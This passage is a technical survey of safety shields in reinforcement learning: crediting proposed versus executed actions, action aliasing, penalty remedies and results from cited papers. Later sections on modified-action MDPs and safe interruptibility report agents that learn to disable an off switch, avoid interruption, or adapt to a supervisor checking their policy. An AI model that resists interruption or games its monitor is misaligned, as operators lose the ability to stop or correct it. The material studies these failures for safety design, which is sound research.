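Even with correct records, the target can be too high if the shield doesn't filter the next proposal. Suppose the best safe action in the next state is worth 2, but the critic values an unsafe action at 5 because that action has never run. If the actor proposes the unsafe action and it isn't filtered, the target (leaving out the bonus) is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 instead of 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. The agent then overvalues the current state because of an action the shield would never permit. Q-learning has the same problem if its maximum includes vetoed actions.

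The actor's update treats the filter less consistently, because it favours proposals with a high value before filtering, *Q(s, p)*, rather than after filtering, *Q(s, F(s, p))*. If the filter would change *p*, the critic may have little training data about *p* and has to extrapolate. A second term in the update penalises proposals that break the filter's constraints, which should move the actor back towards commands in the critic's training data.

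On two tasks in which a cart balances a pole, this method never broke the position limits, and its returns matched or slightly exceeded those of SAC without a filter. By the end of training on one of the tasks, the filter was changing only about 0.02% of proposed actions before they were executed.

On a simulated walking robot, a stricter setting made the filter override 85% of commands. The robot failed to learn to walk effectively, with an average return of about 26, compared with 2,607 at the default setting. This result comes from a single training run, and no comparison run credited the agent's proposed actions, so the failure can't be attributed to which action was recorded.

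Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, use both records, each in a different part of the agent. Their task policy learns with PPO from the probabilities of its proposals and the returns of filtered runs. They define the filtered dynamics and reward as

*f̃(s, p) = f(s, F(s, p))* and *r̃(s, p) = r(s, F(s, p))*

where *f* gives the next state and *r* the reward in the unfiltered system. These definitions make the filter part of the environment, as in a filtered MDP. The filter itself learns during training, so they hold it fixed during each policy update.

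Zhang and colleagues also show that, if the filter is perfect, the best return a policy can achieve in this filtered system equals the best return of any safe policy. This holds from any state from which the system can stay safe. A perfect filter keeps the system in those states and changes a proposed action only when that action would take the system out of them. The proof applies a theorem from *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*. They note that their learned filter is only an approximation, so the result does not guarantee how their deployed controller will perform.

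The safety critic used to train the filter estimates the worst harm that would follow an action if the agent then behaved as safely as possible. It learns off-policy from a replay buffer, which must contain the executed action because the critic's equation uses the real dynamics *f*.

Zhang and colleagues also sometimes hand control to a backup policy trained to minimise harm, which gives the critic experience beyond the task policy's usual behaviour. They add these runs to the replay buffer but not to PPO's data, which is consistent with the gradient formula because the task policy did not sample those actions. On a simple task of controlling position and velocity, replacing the backup runs with ordinary ones lowered the average safety rate from 100% to 83.87%.

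Training the task policy through the filter also helped. In a simulated car benchmark, removing this step cut the return from 19.20 to 8.96 and the safety rate from 100% to 98.44%. On a simulated humanoid with 29 joints that walked near protected areas, the full method was safe in 99.95% of runs and kept 97% of the return of an unfiltered policy.

### When the shield counts as part of the environment

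Bista's *Reinforcement Learning* advises that the critic should learn from the executed action and not only from the unsafe proposal. FAITH's task policy does the opposite, because it treats the filter as part of the environment. The two approaches are compatible because they estimate different things. Let *Q_run(s, a)* be the return if action *a* actually runs, and *Q_prop(s, p)* the return if the agent proposes *p* with the shield on. In both cases the shielded agent continues as usual afterwards. If the shield always makes the same substitution in a given state, then

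*Q_prop(s, p) = Q_run(s, F(s, p))*

In the first worked update, 1.4 estimates *Q_run* for "stay", and in the second it estimates *Q_prop* for "forward". Both estimates are valid, and with enough data they should agree. Sharing the reward between the two actions is also sound, because the two functions are equal for any action the shield permits. The punished proposal's −0.5 is an incentive that the designer added, not an estimate of either function.

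*Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* argues that a transition recorded with the proposed action is generally inconsistent with the critic's equation. This is true for *Q_run*, because the proposed action did not produce the next state, but not for *Q_prop*, because the next state does result from proposing that action with the shield in place.

The textbook's advice is therefore correct when the agent needs to know what an action does in the environment itself, as a safety critic or a planning model does. Crediting the proposal is correct while the shield stays on and Alshiekh and colleagues' conditions for convergence hold (the shield chooses substitutes by a fixed rule, and the agent can see the shield's state). An agent that has learned *Q_run* can still choose among proposals, but it has to pass each one through the shield and look up the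 value of the action that comes out.

Data recorded under the proposed action can become wrong if the shield changes. If the designer removes the two-step wait from the corridor, the entry (cell 3, "forward", −1, cell 3) becomes wrong, because proposing "forward" on arrival would now take the robot to cell 4. The entry (cell 3, "stay", −1, cell 3) remains correct under any shield. If the buffer stores both actions, the agent can keep learning from the executed one and use the new shield to work out what each proposal would now lead to.

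## Why can learning stall when many proposals are replaced by the same safe action?

When an agent credits outcomes to the actions it proposes, proposals that the shield replaces with the same action end up with the same value. The tie between "forward" and "stay" in the corridor was harmless, but ties can stall learning when commands are continuous. Many agents improve a continuous command by moving it slightly in the direction that raises its estimated value, and within a range of tied commands, no direction does. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this effect action aliasing, because projection maps several unsafe proposals to one safe action and the agent cannot tell their outcomes apart.

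### A one-dimensional case

Suppose an action is a single number, actions up to 1 are safe, and the shield executes 1 whenever the agent proposes a larger number. The reward is −(executed action − 0.5)², and each episode lasts one step, so the reward is also the return. The table gives the reward for three proposals and its slope, the rate at which the reward changes as the proposal increases. The last two columns give the reward and slope after subtracting a penalty of 0.1 times the squared difference between the proposed and executed actions.

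| Proposal | Executed action | Reward | Slope | Reward with penalty | Slope with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.09 | −0.6 | −0.09 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.35 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.65 | −0.4 |

At 0.8 the slope is negative, so the agent lowers its proposal towards 0.5, the best action. At 2 the slope is zero, so the agent keeps proposing 2. The shield executes 1 each time, and the agent earns −0.25, although 0.5 would earn 0.

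The penalty gives a slope of −0.2 at 2. With a step size of 1, the proposal falls to 1.8, then 1.64, and so on, approaching the boundary at 1 but never reaching it, because the penalty's slope shrinks to zero there. Exploration noise or a small error in a learned critic can carry the proposal across. Just inside the boundary, the task reward has a slope of −1, which moves the proposal on to 0.5. A fixed penalty for each veto would lower the rewards at 2 and 3 equally and leave the slope between them at zero.

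A policy that samples its proposals can escape the stall without a penalty, but it does so slowly if few of them fall in the safe range. If the agent draws proposals from a normal distribution with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, only about 2% are below 1. The slope of the average reward with respect to the mean is then −0.014, about a fourteenth of the slope the penalty provides.

### The shield in the environment or in the policy

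For commands with several components, Markgraf and colleagues define the projection as

*F(s, p) = argmin ½ ‖a − p‖²*, over all actions *a* that are safe in state *s*

which is the safe action nearest to the proposal *p*. They assume that every point between two safe actions is also safe, so there is exactly one nearest action. Where the boundary of the safe set is smooth, all unsafe proposals on a line at right angles to it have the same projection. At a corner, a whole wedge of proposals does.

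A designer can put this projection in either of two places. The difference matters most for deterministic policies, which output one command *p = π(s)* instead of a probability for each command. In "safe environment" learning, the projection is part of the environment, as in a filtered MDP, and the critic learns *Q_prop*. The agent changes the policy's parameters θ in the direction

*∇_θ π(s) · ∇ₚ Q_prop(s, p)*

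In "safe policy" learning, the projection is the last layer of the policy, so the policy outputs the executed action *a = F(s, p)* and the critic learns *Q_run*. The direction is

*∇_θ π(s) · ∇ₚ F(s, p) · ∇ₐ Q_run(s, a)*

The new factor, *∇ₚ F*, is the Jacobian of the projection, a matrix of the rates at which each executed command changes with each proposed one. To compute it, the designer needs a differentiable optimisation layer, which calculates how the solution to the projection problem changes with the proposal.

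When both critics are exact, the two directions are equal by the chain rule, because *Q_prop(s, p) = Q_run(s, F(s, p))*. If the projection is in the environment, aliasing makes the critic flat in the direction of the correction, since *Q_prop(s, p) = Q_prop(s, b)* when *p* projects to the boundary action *b*. If the projection is in the policy, aliasing instead makes the projection's Jacobian lose rank, so moving the proposal in some direction does not change the executed action.

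An agent can still learn the parts of an action that the shield leaves unchanged. Suppose a robot has two motors, the first motor's speed must not exceed 1, and the reward is −(*a₁* − 2)² − (*a₂* − *a₁*)², so the first motor should run at 2 and the second should match it. The robot proposes (2, 2), the shield executes (1, 2), and the reward is −2. At the executed action, the reward has slopes of 4 and −2 for the two motors. The Jacobian multiplies the first by 0 and the second by 1, which leaves 0 and −2. The robot therefore lowers the second command to 1 and keeps proposing 2 for the first. The shield now executes (1, 1), which is the best safe action, so the robot didn't need the first motor's slope to reach it.

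If the task had required the first motor to run at a speed of 0.5, the robot would have got stuck at (1, 1) instead of reaching (0.5, 0.5). If both motors had a limit of 1 and both proposals exceeded it, the Jacobian would be all zeros, so the robot would learn nothing from that state.

### Same optimum, different learning

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable value is the same in both arrangements, which differ only in where they place the boundary between agent and environment. Any behaviour possible in one is possible in the other, because an agent behind the shield can take any safe action by proposing it.

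For some algorithms, even the individual updates are identical. Advantage actor-critic (A2C), an on-policy method with a random policy, has a critic that estimates the value *V(s)* of states. It judges a proposal by generalised advantage estimation, which adds up the errors

*δ = r + γ V(s′) − V(s)*

over the current and later steps, with decreasing weights. No action appears in this formula, so it makes no difference whether the agent labels the step with the proposal or the executed action. The policy update uses the probability of the proposal in both cases. Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe reinforcement learning via projection on a safe set*, had shown that simple corrections keep such gradients unbiased under projection, whereas projection generally disrupts Q-learning unless the designer changes the method. Starting from the same parameters, A2C therefore learns the same policy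 wherever the designer puts the projection.

Deterministic policies can learn differently depending on whether the projection is inside the policy, because a learned critic is never exact. The zero in the Jacobian is calculated exactly and is always there, but the critic has to learn the flat region in *Q_prop*, and its errors may leave a slope that moves the proposal. Markgraf and colleagues therefore expected aliasing to do more harm with the projection inside the policy.

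Both failures appeared in a test that used a critic trained for a single state of a simulated quadrotor. After 50 policy updates without a shield, the proposal had reached the best action, which was safe. With the projection in the environment, the proposal never entered the safe set, and even its projection was not the best safe action. With the projection in the policy, the proposal did not improve in the direction of the correction. In a similar test on a navigation task, it got stuck at a corner of the safe set.

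Errors in the critic can also push the policy toward unsafe proposals. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) argue that aliasing, where different proposals lead to the same executed action, makes actor-critic methods overvalue unsafe proposals because the filter hides their consequences. They instead use implicit Q-learning, which evaluates only executed actions and trains the policy to imitate the better ones. They trained teams of three simulated robots with a filter, then switched it off so that the robots executed their raw proposals. Robots collided in 98.3% of episodes after training with soft actor-critic and in 8.0% after implicit Q-learning. The two algorithms differ in other ways too, so aliasing may not account for the whole gap.

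### Three ways to restore the slope

The usual remedy with the projection in the environment is to subtract a penalty from the reward that grows with the correction:

*h = w ‖p − F(s, p)‖²*

The weight *w* sets the strength of the penalty. The critic then learns the ordinary value minus the expected discounted sum of penalties, so the learned value is no longer flat beyond the boundary. This squared penalty also gave the best results of those Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tried on their drone.

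When the projection is part of the policy, a reward penalty does not repair the Jacobian, because the update still passes through it. Earlier work instead added *h* directly to the loss that the policy is trained to minimise. This restores the missing direction but counts only the current correction. Suppose a proposal needs no correction now but leads to corrections of size 0.5 in each of the next two steps. With *w* = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the extra loss is zero, but the expected future penalty is 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.81 × 0.25 ≈ 0.43.

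To capture later corrections, Markgraf and colleagues propose a penalty critic, a second network that takes the proposal as input and learns from the target

*y = h + γ Q_pen(s′, p′)*

The policy update passes the ordinary critic's gradient through the projection and subtracts a penalty-critic term, *∇_θ π(s) · ∇ₚ Q_pen(s, p)*, that bypasses the projection. In the illustrations, the extra loss moved the proposal only to the edge of the safe set, while the penalty critic moved it inside.

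*Escaping from Zero Gradient* (2021) avoids the Jacobian without a penalty. As *Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints* (2023) explains, the method uses the Frank-Wolfe algorithm to pick a reference action inside the safe set, then trains the policy towards it. In the one-dimensional case, suppose the safe actions run from 0 to 1 and the policy proposes 2, so the executed action is 1. The algorithm starts at 1, where the slope is −1, so it moves towards the lowest safe action, 0. If it moves a tenth of the way, the reference action is 0.9, and the policy learns to lower its proposal from 2.

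### The experiments

Markgraf and colleagues tested the penalties and the extra loss on four simulated tasks. Two were balancing tasks, one with a pendulum and one with a quadrotor. In the third, a point-like robot had to find the shortest path to a goal past three obstacles, at least one of them between start and goal. In the fourth, a controller ran a building's battery and heat pump, trading off electricity costs against a comfortable temperature.

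They used A2C for random policies and TD3, an off-policy algorithm, for deterministic ones. For each setting, they trained seven agents and evaluated them on ten random seeds. They tried penalty weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2. The table shows TD3's average return at the penalty weight where it was highest, with the average number of interventions in brackets. Returns are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

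| Task | Environment, no penalty | Environment, reward penalty | Policy, no remedy | Policy, extra loss | Policy, penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 (0.01) | −13.2 (0.03) | −10.5 (4.1) | −8.1 (1.3) | −7.5 (16.5) |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 (194.2) | −42.8 (45.9) | −66.3 (199.7) | −49.3 (192.5) | −44.3 (134.9) |
| Navigation | −34.2 (83.9) | −32.7 (80.0) | −51.3 (81.7) | −26.1 (44.0) | −31.0 (42.6) |
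| Building | −16.1 (17.2) | −18.7 (3.1) | −26.5 (23.0) | −13.6 (15.8) | −12.6 (11.7) |

The paper does not state a unit for the interventions. The navigation counts never exceed 100 and the quadrotor counts never exceed 200, which suggests they are totals per test episode.

Without a remedy, putting the projection in the policy gave worse returns on every task except the pendulum, as the theory predicts. Several of those training runs failed to converge on the quadrotor and navigation tasks. Both remedies, the extra loss and the penalty critic, raised the average return on all four tasks. The standard deviations range from about 5 to 23 points, so many of the differences are uncertain. In statistical tests on the first three tasks, at least one remedy always matched or beat the reward penalty.

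The penalty critic did better than the extra loss on the balancing tasks, where the best action often lies inside the safe set, but worse in navigation, where the best safe action usually lies on the boundary. The extra loss improved the quadrotor's return by 17 points, although the number of interventions hardly fell. This is consistent with a policy whose proposals stay just outside the safe set and need only small corrections.

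Differentiating through the projection takes a lot of computation. Without a remedy, TD3 took 3.6 to 12.3 times as long to train with the projection in the policy as with it in the environment.

For A2C the position of the projection makes no difference, so a reward penalty and a penalty critic are also equivalent.

| Task | A2C, no remedy | Reward penalty or penalty critic | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|
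| Pendulum | −177.1 (170.0) | −24.6 (0.5) | −7.1 (11.7) |
| Quadrotor | −66.1 (199.9) | −50.3 (64.0) | −58.6 (198.5) |
| Navigation | −19.5 (56.9) | −22.0 (66.4) | −24.8 (43.7) |

The pendulum result shows that a random policy alone does not reliably escape aliasing. The A2C figures for the building task are less trustworthy because the entries for the extra loss exactly repeat the TD3 entries, and the reward penalty and penalty critic should give the same results but have best returns of −13.4 and −13.0. Both returns are slightly higher than the −14.1 without a remedy.

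### What a penalty costs

A penalty changes what the agent optimises, but this does no harm in the one-dimensional case, because the best proposal, 0.5, needs no correction and so incurs no penalty. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues argue more generally that when the filter is on during training, an optimal policy should never propose an action the filter would change. They caution that in practice the penalty's weight still affects the policy the agent learns, and that nothing guarantees it will propose only safe actions.

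The argument is weaker for a policy whose proposals stay random. Suppose a robot's reward equals its speed, the limit is 1 metre per second, and its proposals have a standard deviation of 0.5. When the mean proposal is 1, the shield corrects half of them. Raising the mean increases the average reward at a rate of 0.5, but a squared penalty with a weight of 2 reduces that reward at a rate of 0.8. The robot therefore lowers its mean proposal to about 0.89, and its average executed speed is about 0.74. Without the penalty, it would keep raising its proposals and drive at almost exactly 1.

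Similar losses occurred in the experiments. With TD3 and the projection in the environment, the reward penalty lowered the average return on the pendulum and building tasks at every penalty weight tested. The pendulum agent hardly ever triggered the shield even without a penalty. At a weight of 2, it never triggered the shield, but its return fell from −11.5 to −45.5.

In navigation with A2C, the same weight lowered the return from −19.5 to −56.1 and raised the number of interventions from 57 to 100. Markgraf and colleagues attribute the poor results on this task partly to the difficulty of weighing performance against safety. Squaring the penalty also makes it very small for small corrections, so a hundred corrections of size 0.1 add up to the same penalty as one of size 1. An agent can therefore reduce its total penalty while triggering the shield more often.

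Gadipudi and colleagues found a more severe case with CBF-RL, an earlier method that penalises interventions and adjusts the reward according to how a robot approaches its safety limits. When three robots had to cross an area with four obstacles, at most 12.4% of the robots reached their goals without the filter, and almost none did with it. Every route passed close to an obstacle or another robot, so the reward discouraged all of them.

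## What does a learning agent come to do about vetoes?

An agent that receives no penalty for vetoes may keep proposing the blocked action, avoid situations where the shield will intervene, or find the best behaviour the shield permits. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that the outcome depends on what the agent's learning algorithm optimises.

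### A decision process with modified actions

The modified-action Markov decision process (MAMDP) adds a function, *P_A(a | π, s)*, to an ordinary MDP. It gives the probability that action *a* runs in state *s* when the agent has policy π. Without a shield, this is *π(a | s)*. Suppose the corridor robot in cell 3 proposes "forward" with probability 0.6 and "stay" with probability 0.4. The shield replaces "forward" with "stay", so *P_A* is 0 for "forward" and 1 for "stay".

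The function takes the whole policy as input, not just one proposed action, so the model also covers a supervisor who inspects or simulates the policy before letting it act, and accidental changes such as a damaged motor. Langlois and Everitt call the agent's own policy the "virtual policy" and the modified behaviour the "empirical policy".

### What each algorithm learns

Langlois and Everitt study Q-learning and two versions of SARSA, all with the same basic update:

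*Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]*

Here *a* is the executed action. The algorithms differ only in *a′*, the next action, whose value enters the target:

- Q-learning uses the action with the highest value in *s′*.
- Virtual Sarsa draws *a′* from the agent's policy, even if the shield would block it.
- Empirical Sarsa uses the action that actually runs in *s′*.

Q-learning's target does not include *P_A*, so its values converge to the optimal values of the MDP without a shield. The shield affects only how often the agent updates each value. The agent therefore proposes actions as if they would always run. Virtual Sarsa converges to the same values if its policy gradually becomes greedy, meaning that it always picks the highest-valued action.

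In empirical Sarsa, the shield affects the target through the next action, *a′*, so an action's value reflects the vetoes that follow it. But when the agent chooses an action, it still compares its options as if the shield won't block the one it picks.

An agent can maximise reward directly, without estimating action values. An evolution strategy, for example, tries out whole policies, measures their total reward and searches near the ones that score well. Any veto that reduces reward also lowers the policy's score, so the method accounts for every such veto.

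Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa converge to the values described above if the agent executes every action in every state infinitely often and the learning rates shrink at a suitable speed. Empirical Sarsa converges only if a stable solution also exists, and sometimes none does. In their example without one, the first action is worth 2, the second is worth −2, and the third gives a reward of 1 and returns the agent to the same state. The discount factor is 0.9, and a supervisor replaces the third action with the second only if the policy is certain to choose the third.

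If the agent currently picks the action worth 2, the third action is worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, so the agent should switch. Once it always chooses the third action, the supervisor steps in, that action's value falls to 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, and the agent should switch back. Mixing the two actions does not help, because the third is better unless the agent always chooses it.

### A two-step example

A small invented task shows how the algorithms differ. In the first state, "left" gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while "right" gives no reward and leads to a second state. There, actions A, B and C give rewards of 3, 2 and 0. The shield always replaces A with C and allows B and C. Future rewards are not discounted, and the agent has already learned that A gives 3, perhaps from training without a shield.

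| Algorithm | Learned value of "right" | First proposal | Proposal in the second state | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning or virtual Sarsa | 3 | right | A | 0 |
| Empirical Sarsa | 0 | left | A, if it gets there | 1 |
| Direct reward maximisation | none needed | right | B | 2 |

The Q-learning agent goes right because it estimates that A will earn 3. The shield executes C instead, and the agent records that C is worth 0. Its estimate for A doesn't change, so it goes right again in the next episode. The agent earns nothing, even though all its estimates accurately describe what the actions do when they run.

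The empirical Sarsa agent learns that C runs whenever it goes right and proposes A, so it values "right" at 0 and goes left for a reward of 1. Going right and proposing B would earn 2, but the agent still ranks A first in the second state. Direct reward maximisation compares the returns of complete policies and finds that "right, then B" earns the most.

These results describe what training produces. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, point out that a training process adapts when the effects of actions change, but a policy with frozen weights generally does not. If a designer added the shield only after an evolution strategy had finished training, the policy would still propose "right, then A" and earn 0.

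### When the blocked action never runs

The example assumed that the agent knew the value of A. If a perfect shield is in place from the start of training, the estimate for A stays at its initial value, like the estimate for "forward" in the corridor. The convergence proofs then no longer apply, because they require every action to run infinitely often in every state.

The result then depends on the number the designer used to initialise the Q-table. If the initial estimate for A is below 2, B eventually has the highest value. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa propose B and earn 2, the best possible return. If the initial estimate is above 2, the agents behave as in the table above.

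More exploration does not solve the problem, because the shield replaces A every time the agent proposes it, even at random. Langlois and Everitt note that no general exploration rule can guarantee the condition, because it concerns the actions that run, not the ones the agent proposes.

An imperfect shield can lower the agent's return. Suppose the shield fails to block A once in every thousand proposals and the initial estimate is 0. A Q-learning agent eventually learns that A is worth 3 and then proposes it every time. Its average return is then 0.003, compared with 2 behind a perfect shield.

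### Tests with a supervisor, an off switch and whisky

Langlois and Everitt compared the algorithms in a small task where the agent chooses to work in simulation or in reality. In both places it can complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. The honest option gives a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the flaw gives 1 more in either place. A supervisor checks the policy when the agent enters the real task and may replace the agent's action with "abort", for a reward of −3.

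In all 100 training runs, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa chose reality, tried to exploit the flaw and had their action replaced, for an average return close to −3. Empirical Sarsa accounted for the replacement and chose simulation, where it earned close to 1. All three had started with the honest policy only because of how the program broke ties between equal values. That policy earned nearly 2, so learning lowered their returns.

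The evolution strategy found the policy with the highest return but needed orders of magnitude more training data. Like some other learners, it adapts to the monitor itself. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably preferable here despite their low returns, because their behaviour makes the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor.

The other two tests come from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). In the off-switch task, a robot crosses a warehouse through a corridor where, half the time, an interruption stops it for the rest of the episode. The robot can prevent this by taking a longer path over a button that disables the off switch. The designer wants it to avoid the button.

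In the whisky task, the agent walks towards a coin worth 50 and passes a flask of whisky worth 5. Drinking the whisky makes most of its later actions random, so it takes much longer to reach the coin. Here the designer wants the agent to foresee the effect and walk around the flask. Langlois and Everitt used a smaller grid, where random moves do less harm, so they biased the random actions away from the coin. Their plots for the two tasks show averages over 15 training runs per algorithm, although their appendix gives the number as 10.

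| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | no | yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | no | yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | yes | no |
| Evolution strategy | yes | no |

Each algorithm gets one task right and the other wrong. In both tasks, an early move determines whether something will modify the agent's later actions. An algorithm that ignores modifications has no reason to disable the switch, but also no reason to avoid the whisky. One that anticipates them disables the switch and avoids the whisky. The off-switch result is less clear for virtual Sarsa because individual runs sometimes fluctuated between the two strategies, which Langlois and Everitt attribute to a fixed learning rate.

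The choice of *a′* in the target predicts an agent's behaviour better than whether it learns off-policy or on-policy, the distinction Leike and colleagues used to explain such differences. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample to their explanation because it is on-policy but behaves like Q-learning.

One result from Leike and colleagues' work with deep networks fits this account. They trained Rainbow, a deep version of Q-learning that can add up the rewards from several real steps before it uses an estimated value. With three steps, its target included rewards from actions that the whisky had already made random, and the agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky. In their main tests, they used one step to keep the algorithm fully off-policy.

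### Recording the action before the modification

A designer can get the right behaviour in both tasks by choosing which action the agent records. If the agent records its proposal *p*, the modification becomes part of the environment, as in a filtered MDP. When the modification is random, as it is after the whisky, the transition rule averages over the actions that may run, where *P_A(a | p, s)* is the probability that *a* runs after the proposal *p*:

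*P̃(s′ | s, p) = Σₐ P_A(a | p, s) P(s′ | s, a)*

After the whisky, proposing a step towards the coin usually leads somewhere else. A Q-learning agent that records its proposals learns this and avoids the flask. In the two-step example, the same agent learns that proposing A earns 0, so it proposes B and earns 2. The convergence condition also becomes easy to meet, because the agent now only has to *propose* every action infinitely often.

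If the designer let the agent plan around the off switch, however, a Q-learning agent would learn that interruptions lower its return and would disable the switch. The designer therefore has to decide for each kind of modification whether the agent should plan around it. Planning around vetoes raises the return when the shield will stay in place, but planning around an interruption that the operator wants to keep available can give the agent a reason to prevent it.

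Langlois and Everitt add that this method works only if the modification depends solely on what the policy does in the current state. An ordinary post-shield meets this condition when the agent can see the shield's state. The supervisor in the simulation task does not meet it, because its decision about the real task also depends on what the policy does in other states.

### Safe interruptibility

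An earlier theoretical paper on the off-switch problem, *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016), describes a robot that gets more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them indoors. It rains half the time, and when it does, a human has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. These interruptions give the robot an incentive to stay indoors, although the designer wanted it to prefer the outdoor work.

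Orseau and Armstrong model an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy. A function *I(s)*, with values from 0 to 1, determines whether an interruption should begin in state *s*. It might be 1 once an operator has pressed a stop button, for example. The factor θ, also between 0 and 1, limits the probability, so that an interruption begins with probability *θ I(s)*. During the interruption the agent follows the policy *π_INT*. Both *I* and θ are part of the agent: they describe how it reacts to the button, not how likely the operator is to press it. The action that runs then has the probability

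*θ I(s) π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θ I(s)) π(a | s)*

A learning agent is safely interruptible if, despite the interruptions, its own policy approaches the one that would be best if no interruption ever occurred again. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning has this property but Sarsa does not.

Their counterexample for Sarsa has two states and a discount factor of 0.5. In the home state, the agent can stay for a reward of 0.9 per step or leave for a reward of 1. In the other state, it can keep earning 1 per step, but an interruption there forces it to return home with a reward of 0. Without interruptions, leaving is worth 2 and staying is worth 1.8. If θ is at least 0.5, leaving is worth less than 1.75, so Sarsa learns to stay at home, where nobody interrupts it. Their remedy, Safe Sarsa, draws *a′* from the agent's own policy, as virtual Sarsa does.

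The proofs again require every action to run infinitely often in every state. Orseau and Armstrong achieve this by keeping θ below 1 and letting it rise towards 1 over time. For example, they give the schedule θ = 1 − *c′* / log *t*, where *t* is the number of steps and *c′* is a constant no greater than 1. With *c′* = 1, the agent would still ignore about 7% of button presses after a million steps. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) also notes that the method works only if θ rises slowly enough.

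The schedule suits an operator who can tolerate a missed interruption. A safety shield following it would sometimes have to let unsafe actions through, though less and less often. A designer therefore cannot have both a perfect shield and this guarantee that Q-learning will learn the best unshielded policy.

*Enter the Matrix* proposes a different method that deliberately gives up state consistency. When someone interrupts the agent, the system keeps sending it inputs and rewards as if it were still acting. The interruption therefore doesn't reduce the reward the agent learns from, but the agent's records describe actions that never ran in the real environment.

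*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) extends the theory to several agents that learn at once. Its definition requires that each agent's update, given the actions that were executed, does not depend on how likely interruptions are. Q-learning meets this requirement if every agent can see all the others' actions. Plain Sarsa does not, because its update uses a next action that an interruption may have chosen.

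Even Q-learning fails when several agents learn together and each sees only its own actions, because interrupting one agent changes what happens to the others, and they cannot tell that an interruption caused the result. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that the agents can solve this by discarding interrupted steps, provided they can detect them. Orseau and Armstrong had warned that removing interrupted histories is likely to introduce a bias. That bias does not arise in the multi-agent setting the proof covers, because the remaining steps have the same transition probabilities as uninterrupted learning.

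### Policy gradients and recurrent networks

Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that search directly for a policy can be safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt tested one such method, REINFORCE, in a game with three actions worth 1, 0 and −1. The modification favoured whichever actions the policy gave low probability. The average reward was −0.54 for REINFORCE, −0.46 for Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa, and 0.55 for the evolution strategy. They report that REINFORCE behaves differently from all the other algorithms and leave an exact account of its behaviour to future work.

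*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test using a deep network with memory. It extends the MAMDP to agents that cannot see the full state. The agent, a recurrent network trained with PPO, steers a simulated drone across a 20-metre square with ten other moving aircraft. In some training episodes, another controller takes over the steering for half a second to two seconds. During that time, the network continues to update its memory and propose actions, but the drone doesn't carry them out.

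Conrad and colleagues train the critic on the returns that the executed actions produced. For the policy, they set the advantage, which measures how much better an action did than expected, to zero on every overridden step. A blocked proposal therefore receives no credit or blame for an outcome it did not cause. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, by contrast, credit each of their drone's proposals with the result of the filtered action.

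Conrad and colleagues' method still lets overrides influence the policy. They calculate the advantages before setting any to zero, so an action taken shortly before an override still receives credit or blame for what happens during it. This resembles empirical Sarsa, which accounts for later vetoes but not the present one. However, the overrides in their training began at random times, regardless of the agent's behaviour, so the experiment does not test whether such an agent would learn to avoid them.

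Conrad and colleagues studied what happens when the agent regains control after an override. They flew each policy in pairs of simulations with the same starting conditions, one with an override and one without. They compared a standard recurrent network, which received its recent executed actions, with three designs that also received the last proposed action and a flag for whether an override had replaced it.

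With the standard network, the interrupted drone later collided in 15% of pairs where the uninterrupted one did not. With the other designs, this fell to between 4% and 6%. The share of missions that failed only because of the override fell from 23% to between 7% and 14%. The executed action alone was therefore not enough for the standard network to recover well. However, the other designs also processed their inputs differently, so the extra information may not explain the whole gain.

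The harm came partly from the network's memory and partly from the drone's changed position. When Conrad and colleagues copied the memory from an interrupted flight into an uninterrupted one, without changing the drone's position or current observation, the collision rate rose by 4.6%. Resetting the memory at the end of an override made collisions more frequent, because it also erased useful information about the traffic.

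One long override caused more failures than several short ones of the same total length. Only the interrupted flight failed in about 48% of all pairs with a single 20-step override, compared with about 30% with four five-step overrides. The breaks between the short overrides may have let the network bring its memory back in line with its own flying.

The test most similar to a shield used a controller that always intervened when another aircraft came within 2 metres. With two of the new designs, only the interrupted flight failed in about 24% and 29% of all pairs, compared with about 47% for the third, which kept information about overrides in a separate memory. The third design did little better than the standard network. Conrad and colleagues suggest that it did worse than the other two because information about the override could not influence how the network remembered the traffic. They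 caution that the trials are preliminary, that the simulation is two-dimensional and that more training runs would make the results more reliable.

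## What happens when a shield is added after training or taken away?

Conrad and colleagues included overrides in training because their drone would be overridden later. A designer may instead add a shield to a finished policy, which is then interrupted in ways that never happened in training. If a designer trains a policy behind a shield and then removes the shield, the policy may never have learned which actions are dangerous.

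### Two mismatches

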